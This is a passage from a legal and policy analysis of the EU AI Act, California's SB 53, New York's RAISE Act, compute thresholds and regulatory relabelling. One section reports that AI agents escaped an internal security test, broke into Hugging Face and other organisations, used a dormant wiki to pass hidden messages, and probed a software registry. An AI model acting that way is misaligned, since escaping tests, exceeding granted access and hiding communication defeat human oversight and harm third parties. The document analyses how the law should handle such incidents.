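Under that paragraph, the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents all help determine a system's intended purpose. If they present the system as useful across a wide range of tasks, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude the high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of such a use and the use is reasonably foreseeable. A bare statement excluding high-risk uses does not help if the provider's examples or positioning of the product promote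 them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The same writing assistant could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on how the firm presents it. It would be high-risk if the brochure offered help with any text and never mentioned assessment, or if the terms of service forbade marking but a video on the firm's website showed a teacher with a stack of marked essays. It would probably not be high-risk if everything the firm published said that nobody should use the product to assess students, and the sales staff kept to that.

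Colorado's new law applies a similar idea to chatbots. Marketing also matters under it, but otherwise the maker only needs a prohibition in its usage policy. The Commission would want that prohibition in every document.

The maker of an ordinary chatbot advertises it for almost everything, and anyone can foresee that people will ask it to rank job applicants, assess a borrower or mark an essay. Read literally, paragraph 12 makes the chatbot high-risk unless its maker has consistently excluded each of these uses. The maker would then owe the full set of high-risk duties for a product that most people use to draft emails and look things up. It is hard to see how a company could carry out data governance for hiring, credit and policing at the same time. This outcome would also fit poorly with the law's aim of regulating AI by its use and leaving most systems alone.

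A provider could also argue in court that the Commission's draft turns foreseeable misuse into intended use. Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to what the provider has specified, and the Commission accepts in paragraph 10 of the draft that reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside it. Two paragraphs later, the Commission relies on what is feasible and foreseeable to bring uses within the intended purpose.

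The reply on the definition is fairly good. A use is misuse only if it goes against a purpose that the provider has stated. A firm that offers its product for every task has offered it for marking essays, so a teacher who uses it that way is not going against its stated purpose.

The reply to the objection about burden is that a chatbot's maker can avoid the duties by properly excluding the listed uses, and that a company that wants to sell to recruiters, banks and schools should bear the same costs as a specialist competitor. The rule is less convincing as a protection for pupils. Paragraph 12 requires consistent descriptions but does not require the chatbot to refuse to mark essays, so a maker could comply by rewriting its website. The rule would stop a firm from marketing to schools under a general label, the case that worried Yew and colleagues, but teachers could still mark essays with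 an ordinary chatbot.

The paragraph has limited legal force. The European Commission notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers will still classify their own systems, supervised by national authorities. Even so, the approach has a practical advantage over New York's test, where only the employer knows how much weight a score gets. An official who suspects the writing assistant can begin by comparing the brochure with the terms of service, and most of these documents are public. This should make a penalty more likely for firms that market to schools and deny it in the small print.

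### Tools that never go on sale

A company can rarely avoid the Act by keeping an AI system in-house. The Act covers providers who put a system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use. A supermarket chain that built its own CV screener and never sold it would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system.

For general-purpose models the text is less clear. The Act applies to providers who place a model on the market but has no parallel wording for providers who put one into service. This matters because a laboratory may use its newest model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

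Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in advanced AI, argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that recital 97 closes most of this gap. It reasons that employees seldom work with a bare model and instead use it inside a coding tool or an agent, with permissions and links to the company's files, and that this combination is a system. On this reading, when the laboratory puts the system into service for its own staff, recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market, so the model duties apply. Kwon and Casper reach the same view by the same reasoning in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), but add that nobody has yet tested the boundaries.

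The laboratory's best answer is an exception in the same recital, under which the model duties do not apply where a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. The exception would cover a model that only summarised a laboratory's meeting notes, but probably not one that wrote the laboratory's commercial software. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the code written inside the company, and it is hard to call work on that scale inessential to Anthropic's products.

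The rules also require a link to the EU. Apollo Research suggests that a system meets this requirement if staff in Europe use it or its output. A laboratory that wanted to stay outside the rules could try to keep an unreleased model and its output away from its European offices, but this would be awkward for a company whose engineers in several countries share the same code.

The exemption for AI built and used solely for scientific research is narrower than it sounds. The Act does not define scientific research, so Apollo Research infers its meaning from recital 25 and EU chemicals law, both of which distinguish science from work aimed at a product. A model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would qualify, and so would a simulation of how a fruit fly walks. Kwon and Casper think that using an AI system to speed up development of the next commercial model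 would not qualify.

Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, is harder to pin down. Almost every product goes through this stage, and Kwon and Casper point out that an internal tool may move from experiment to everyday use without any event that marks the change. A team tries a new model, keeps it because it works, and some months later the company depends on it. The company decides when to call this deployment, and outsiders have no release date to go by.

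Regulators also see less of a model that stays in-house. Model providers can sign the Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties. Under the Code, a provider must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For an internal model, the Office mostly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

Two American states explicitly regulate internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law in late 2025, require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word, so it is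 unclear when the requirement applies.

### The test agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement of the Act began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents that the Office judged insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The October reports mention no finding that either company had broken the Act.

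Lawyers doubt that the Office can go further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

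Scannell's reading seems to fit the text better. Whether the Act applies depends mostly on what a company does with its product, such as selling it or putting it to use, and an escape is neither. Article 2(8) leaves "testing in real world conditions" outside the exemption, but this doesn't seem to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial that a company runs to gather data, and nobody planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers. The official's position makes more sense as policy, because the case for exempting tests depends on their effects staying inside the laboratory.

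Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but it may not have had to. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on unreleased models from a Chinese news site, the legal commentator Zhang Ying traces the gap to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

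Other lawyers think the Act reaches further. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, may explain how both could be true. OpenAI wrote that the internal model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the incident, which implies that other models had smaller ones. If any of those was already on sale, OpenAI would have had a duty to report for that model, regardless of the unreleased one's status. If a future incident involved only an unreleased model, the duty would depend on whether the company's staff had already been using it for ordinary work, which would bring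 the model under recital 97.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does not settle whether the Act covers unreleased models. It gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Kwon and Casper note that this reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including the time before release. But the code applies only to models that the Act already covers, so a signatory could still argue that neither applies to an unreleased model.

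Companies also have to judge whether an incident is serious. OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Independent security researchers said that in May the agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems.

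Accounts of the wiki case conflict. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported in early September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson quoted by The Next Web would not say when the report arrived, although the incident dated from the spring and Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay.

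Nobody has shown that the wiki case caused measurable harm. The Act defines a serious incident by a list of outcomes, such as death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A model that behaves in ways its developer never intended may not trigger any duty if no such outcome follows. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That reading could be sincere, and the company's report on Hugging Face suggests that it did not treat every test as outside the Act. But independent researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, brought both the wiki and RubyGems cases to light, so a company that reads the duty narrowly faces little risk unless an outsider notices.

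## Can a powerful model stay below a compute threshold?

A provider's systemic-risk duties, such as reporting serious incidents, depend mostly on whether the amount of computation it used in training exceeds a threshold, and the provider calculates that amount itself. California's safety law uses a threshold ten times higher to decide which models it covers.

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training a less capable model, in which case the threshold has done no harm. It can also match the capability of a model above the threshold by using a method that the compute count leaves out.

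### What the number measures

Training a model means showing it examples and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an approximate formula for large language models:

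C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. The six arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

A provider can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At that speed, 100 chips reach 10²³ operations in about 23 days. In the same time, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ and 100,000 reach 10²⁶.

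Lawmakers chose training compute as the measure because researchers had found that a model's performance improves predictably as compute grows. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, training compute is also easy to measure and verify, hard to manipulate, and possible to estimate before training begins, so a developer knows in advance which rules will apply. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so it can be a poor guide to the risks lawmakers cared about. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the AI Act's thresholds as one-dimensional and as a significant departure from the Act's original design, which defined AI systems without reference to any particular technology.

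### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it triggers | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Enforced since August 2026 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Computation that directly updates the parameters |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Enforced since August 2026 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | All computation that adds to the model's capabilities |
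| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Transparency duties, with the strictest for developers above $500 million in revenue | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | The same as California |

The 10²³ threshold is in the guidelines, not the Act, and is only indicative. A model below it can still be general-purpose if it handles many tasks well, and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the current figure in July 2026, after the Act was amended.

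The Act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ compute threshold matches the most advanced models. A provider can contest this, but it must meet the duties while the Commission considers its argument, and it can't cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A European provider that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duties.

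California cannot designate models below its compute threshold, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside SB 53. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer above the threshold has the heavier duties only if it also meets a revenue test, which includes its affiliates' revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little has only the lighter duties.

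New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature replaced that definition with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has enacted a similar law.

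Congress has passed neither of two federal proposals, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The Great American AI Act largely follows the states' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but sets a minimum revenue even for an ordinary "frontier developer". It would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July 2026, classifies developers by revenue and qualifying expenditure. According to the office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a large developer has revenue above $50 million and expenditure of at least $1 billion, and a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and expenditure of at least $10 billion. Licensed outside bodies would assess each very large developer's safety framework. These tiers go some way towards regulating the company instead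 of the model.

### Fine-tuning after the main training run

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that could produce a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They wrote with the AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order in mind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶.

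The simplest technique is fine-tuning. Developers usually pre-train a model on a huge amount of general data, which takes most of the computation, and then fine-tune it on a smaller, carefully selected dataset. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it on general data with another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but a rule with a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover the model if it counted only pre-training.

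Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training and tens of thousands of people do it. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model in general. In the standard scaling data, a model's error is proportional to its compute raised to the power −0.15. The error has to fall by about 2% for 95% confidence that the improvement is real, and this takes 14.4% more compute, since 0.98 raised to the power −1/0.15 is 1.144. They round this up to 15% and propose that fine-tuning should count once it passes that share of the original compute, whether in one round or several.

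The EU and California now go further and count all the fine-tuning that a developer does on its own model, which formally closes this route. The route stays partly open when a different company does the fine-tuning, because the EU then applies a separate rule.

The 15% figure also rests on the assumption that extra training is more of the same. Targeted training can achieve much more with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its original compute. In a later and more extreme case, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with worked answers that a Google model had written. The training took 16 H100 chips 26 minutes, or about 10¹⁹ operations by the Commission's hardware formula, a few millionths of the original model's training compute.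 The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Mathematics is a narrow test, and the original model had probably learned most of the necessary skills already. But no threshold based on a share of the original compute would pick up a change like this.

### Learning from an existing model

The s1 model is also an example of reusing an existing model. In distillation, the best-known form of reuse, a "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" model learns from them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10.

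That figure is an upper limit, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some of it comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent that learned from teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Other examples show only that a student is much smaller than its teacher, not that it performs as well. In the one direct comparison of language models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

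Even a factor of 2.5 matters near a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses it to train a student with 8 × 10²⁴, and releases only the student. The student is below the EU's threshold, and under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to train the teacher need not count towards the student's total.

Two other passages in the guidelines support the opposite conclusion. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as one model throughout its life, and cites distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. On this view, a student that is just a compressed version of its teacher might be the same model, while a student with its own large pre-training run probably isn't. The guidelines also treat essential internal use of a model as putting it on the market, and a teacher that generates training data for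 a commercial model seems to meet that test. The developer could argue that generating the data is development work, which the Act exempts, and no court has ruled on this.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering a distilled model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or making the threshold 10 times lower for reused models. The second proposal would lower the EU's threshold to 10²⁴ for these models. New York's RAISE Act initially did something like the first by covering distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment removed them, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an opinion piece for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

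### Enlarging a smaller model

A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it has already been trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this method reduced training compute by 20% to 76%. The 76% reduction was for an image model, and in the same experiment the reductions for two small language models were 39% and 60%.

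Suppose a model would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch. A 50% saving would bring it down to 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold, but a 20% saving would leave it above, at 1.28 × 10²⁵. A developer would need to know the saving quite accurately before relying on this route, but the experiments used models far smaller than those near the threshold.

Some of the apparent saving is compute that the developer used earlier. In 2025 the Commission closed that gap by requiring providers that build on existing parameters to count the compute used to train them. If the small model took 3 × 10²⁴ and the enlargement 8 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the Act presumes systemic risk. A gap remains when the total is smaller than training from scratch would have required. Pistillo and Villalobos propose addressing this by lowering the EU's threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10²⁴, or to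 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. Regulators would then be treating an efficient training method as suspicious, even though most developers would use it to save money.

### More computing when the model is used

A developer can also use more compute per request, by letting the model reason at greater length or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request has roughly the same effect as using 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

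By these estimates, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ if it used 1,000 times the normal computing per answer. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵, so the model would fall below it but could perform like a model above it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators add the equivalent training compute to the total.

They also thought developers might rarely use the method to avoid a rule, because it makes every answer 1,000 times more expensive, which would be ruinous for a product with millions of users. They said enforcement would be hard too, because hundreds of models were already above 10²³ and a regulator would have to watch how people used each of them. A developer also can't report in advance how long a model will work on a problem, because the user often decides that.

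Since then, it has become normal to sell AI that does heavy computing each time it is used. Maldonado notes that much of the cost and compute of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, comes from responding to queries. For a customer with one valuable problem, the cost argument is therefore weaker than it was. None of the thresholds in the table include this computing.

### A modification just below one third

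Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated firm modified it with another 9 × 10²⁴, the firm would have used 30% of the original compute and would not become the provider under this rule.

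A third of the original model's training compute is 10²⁵ operations, so the firm is 10% below the threshold. It does not become a provider and has none of a model provider's duties, although the modified model took 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train in total. If the firm had used 1.1 × 10²⁵, it would have been the provider of a model with systemic risk, with all the duties of that class, but its technical documentation would have had to cover only its own changes.

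The Commission drew the line there because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That seems doubtful for a modification of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 9,000 H100 chips for more than three weeks and nearly reaches the threshold at which a new model is presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the line at present and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It also justifies a relative test by saying that the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

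If the firm can't be expected to know how much compute the laboratory used and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the line with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same modification would make the firm a provider. A firm near the line therefore gains by obtaining a figure or making a generous estimate. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. If the firm estimates 3 × 10²⁵, the line is 10²⁵, but the true value could be 2.1 × 10²⁵, which would put the line at 7 × 10²⁴, less than the firm used.

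### Several modifications in a row

The firm might make the same modification again six months later. Together, the two would use 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification" and does not explain how to treat a series of modifications.

If each change counts separately against the original model, the firm never becomes a provider as long as each one stays below 10²⁵. If the changes are added together, the firm becomes a provider with the second. On a reading that favours the firm even more, each modified model becomes the new "original", so the limit on each change keeps rising. A firm that always stopped just short of a third of the current total could then take the model from 3 × 10²⁵ to about 4, 5.3 and 7.1 × 10²⁵ in three steps, more than doubling the total without becoming a provider.

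Adding successive modifications together fits the guidelines best. The Commission's test is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is only an indication of that. Two changes can meet the test as surely as one. The Commission also adds up everything a provider does to its own model, so it would be odd to treat a modifier more leniently for working in stages. Pistillo and Villalobos also proposed counting fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". But the guidelines are not binding, and a firm that relied on the literal wording would have a reasonable argument.

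The question is harder if different firms make the changes. Suppose firm A adds 9 × 10²⁴ and publishes the result, and then firm B adds another 9 × 10²⁴. Adding these up would make B responsible for work it did not do and may not be able to measure, but treating them separately would let two cooperating firms split one large modification between them. The Commission partly addresses this by treating a company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market as the provider. An authority would still have to prove that B was working for A.

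### Does synthetic training data count?

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The compute used to generate this synthetic data counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ threshold if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes the compute for discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count toward the threshold, since it may be impossible to tell such data apart from the rest of the internet. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on training and 3 × 10²⁴ on generating data. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, only 8 × 10²⁴ counts, which is below the threshold, though the model is the same. The Commission makes no exception for developers that publish their own data.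 Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which should discourage most developers.

The count also excludes compute spent on failed data-generation experiments. A developer that throws away a bad batch of data may therefore have to decide whether the batch was discarded samples, whose compute counts, or a failed experiment, whose compute doesn't.

Under the one-third rule, whether compute used to generate data counts seems to depend on the size of the original model. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, so generating data does not count. For a model with systemic risk, it uses the broader total. In the worked example, using a further 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic data would probably take the firm from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make it a provider. California's definition covers training and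 modification but does not mention generating data.

### GPT-5 and the Navier–Stokes proof

A new model can be more capable than an older one without using more training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 took less compute to train, although it is the more capable model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which at the time brought larger gains than another increase in pre-training. OpenAI published no compute figure for either model, so this is an outside estimate. If it is right, a regulator that ranked the two by training compute would have placed the less capable model higher.

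In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work for one agent. Running 10,000 copies of a model for four days doesn't change the model's training compute.

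The two results matter here because a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could use the same methods, but neither is evidence that OpenAI was trying to do so. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, no American threshold was in force, because President Trump had revoked the executive order and California had not yet enacted SB 53. Both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were probably above the EU's threshold, so using less compute would not have spared OpenAI any duties there. There is also no sign that the model in the Navier–Stokes work was below a threshold. OpenAI had ordinary reasons to choose the methods that worked best.

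### Thresholds as a first filter

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that a regulator can't test every model and needs a simple way to decide which ones deserve a closer look. Developers can calculate a model's compute before training it, which leaves little to argue about. This defence doesn't depend on the thresholds being accurate. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024. A developer that uses the techniques above usually still needs to start from a powerful model that somebody trained with a great deal of compute. In most cases the threshold will catch that teacher or original model, even if it misses the product.

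The defence is better for the EU than for California. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, so it can still cover a model the filter misses. Under SB 53, the compute threshold alone decides whether a model is covered. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

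A legislature could define frontier models by their capabilities instead of training compute. California came close in May 2024 with SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53. One version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A distilled or enlarged model with that performance would have been covered, however little compute its training used. After developers and others objected, the legislature replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only narrow the bill's coverage. The governor vetoed the bill.

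Capability tests also have problems. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only after paying to train it. The score also depends on how much computing the model may use during the test. A model that fails with one attempt at each problem may pass with 1,000, so a legal test would have to fix the budget, and a developer could then argue about the budget. The EU's definition is already partly a capability test, since the Act refers to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but in practice classification depends mostly on compute. The Commission still has to specify the tests, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission gave further work on the systemic-risk criteria low priority for the year.

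Maldonado favours a definition that regulators would update as the most advanced models improve, which would keep the number of regulated models small. The first notable model above 10²⁶, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. However, some risks do not shrink when better models arrive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. A model that can give such help does not become safer when other models can give it too.

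Regulators could also revise the threshold, which the AI Act allows the Commission to do without new legislation. So far the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission listed a review for 2026, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April it had not committed to a change, although dozens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

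DeepSeek's models are the best argument for lowering the EU's threshold. The Chinese company reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the Commission's formula, this comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in several tests. DeepSeek had its own reasons to use less compute, including American limits on chip exports, and nobody has shown that the EU's threshold was one of them. The law firm Pinsent Masons observed that a lower threshold would recognise DeepSeek's influence on other developers, while a higher one would fit the EU's wish to reduce the regulatory burden.

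Both concerns could be met if the threshold stayed low and providers of unremarkable models could quickly rebut the presumption it creates. The Act already lets a provider contest this presumption, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts have supported pairing a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. However, providers could exploit an easy rebuttal process, because they supply most of the evidence about what their models can do.

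## Where has relabelling been documented?

The AI Act is too new to have produced a documented case of relabelling, but older rules on automation have produced several. The best-documented cases involve self-driving cars, AI chips for export and health software. In each field, a company explained publicly or to a regulator why its product fell outside a rule, and the regulator responded. These explanations show what the company argued, but rarely its reasons for wanting to avoid the rule.

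### Uber and the person in the driver's seat

On 14 December 2016 Uber launched a service in San Francisco with Volvo cars that it promoted as self-driving. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and 20 other companies were testing with permits, but Uber had not applied for one. Within hours the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened legal action.

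According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*, California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Uber argued its cars did not meet the definition because they needed an operator in the driver's seat. Uber added that Tesla had not needed approval for Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that also required a person to watch the road.

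The weaker form of the argument, that a car with somebody monitoring it is not autonomous, conflicts with the state's testing rules. Those rules, which Autoblog (2014) reproduced, required every test car to have a driver whom the manufacturer had certified as competent. If a monitoring driver took a car outside the definition, none of the 20 permit holders would have needed a permit.

The stronger form of the argument is that Uber's software could not yet drive continuously without help, so the cars lacked the ability described in the definition. On this reading, a company would need a testing permit only once its software could drive alone, and could test all its earlier, less reliable versions without one. The wording allowed this, though lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted it.

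Uber refused again on 16 December, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). Five days later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, and Uber took them off the road. The DMV did not have to ask a court to interpret the definition because it also controlled the cars' registrations, and few software regulators have a comparable power.

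Uber's motive has to be inferred, because no internal document has settled the question. A permit cost only $150, so the fee doesn't explain the refusal. Permit holders also had to report crashes and times when a person took over from the software. A commentary in The Christian Science Monitor's *California lives up to its threat* concluded that Uber wanted to avoid these reports. Uber said publicly that the state applied its rules unevenly, and the comparison with Tesla gave that some support.

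Uber had told California that its test cars needed no permit because a person sat at the wheel. It obtained one in March 2017, but it had already moved much of its testing to Arizona, where one of its cars struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road in March 2018. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, recalls that the safety operator was watching a television show on her phone. Having a person at the wheel did not prevent the death, though a permit might not have either, since a driver can look at a phone under any rules.

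Uber later left the business and has now returned through partners. In November 2026 it began testing Lucid cars with software from Nuro, another developer, in Palo Alto and three nearby cities. These cars have nobody at the wheel, so Uber can no longer use its 2016 argument for them.

### How California changed its definition

California's rules now rely on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the software does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 don't require a person to take over. Cars at Level 3 and above need an autonomous vehicle permit.

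California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the version of the testing rules that took effect in April 2022, addresses the weak form of Uber's argument by providing that the presence of an employee or contractor who monitors the car "shall not affect" its classification. A manufacturer could still make the stronger argument, that its software was not ready, because the rules excluded driver-assistance systems that could not drive on a sustained basis without a person's constant control or active monitoring.

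California's DMV proposed a new definition of "autonomous vehicle" in April 2025, and the final rules were approved on 28 April 2026. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an autonomous vehicle is one that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. A prototype that needs constant supervision can now be covered if its maker intends it to operate at one of those levels.

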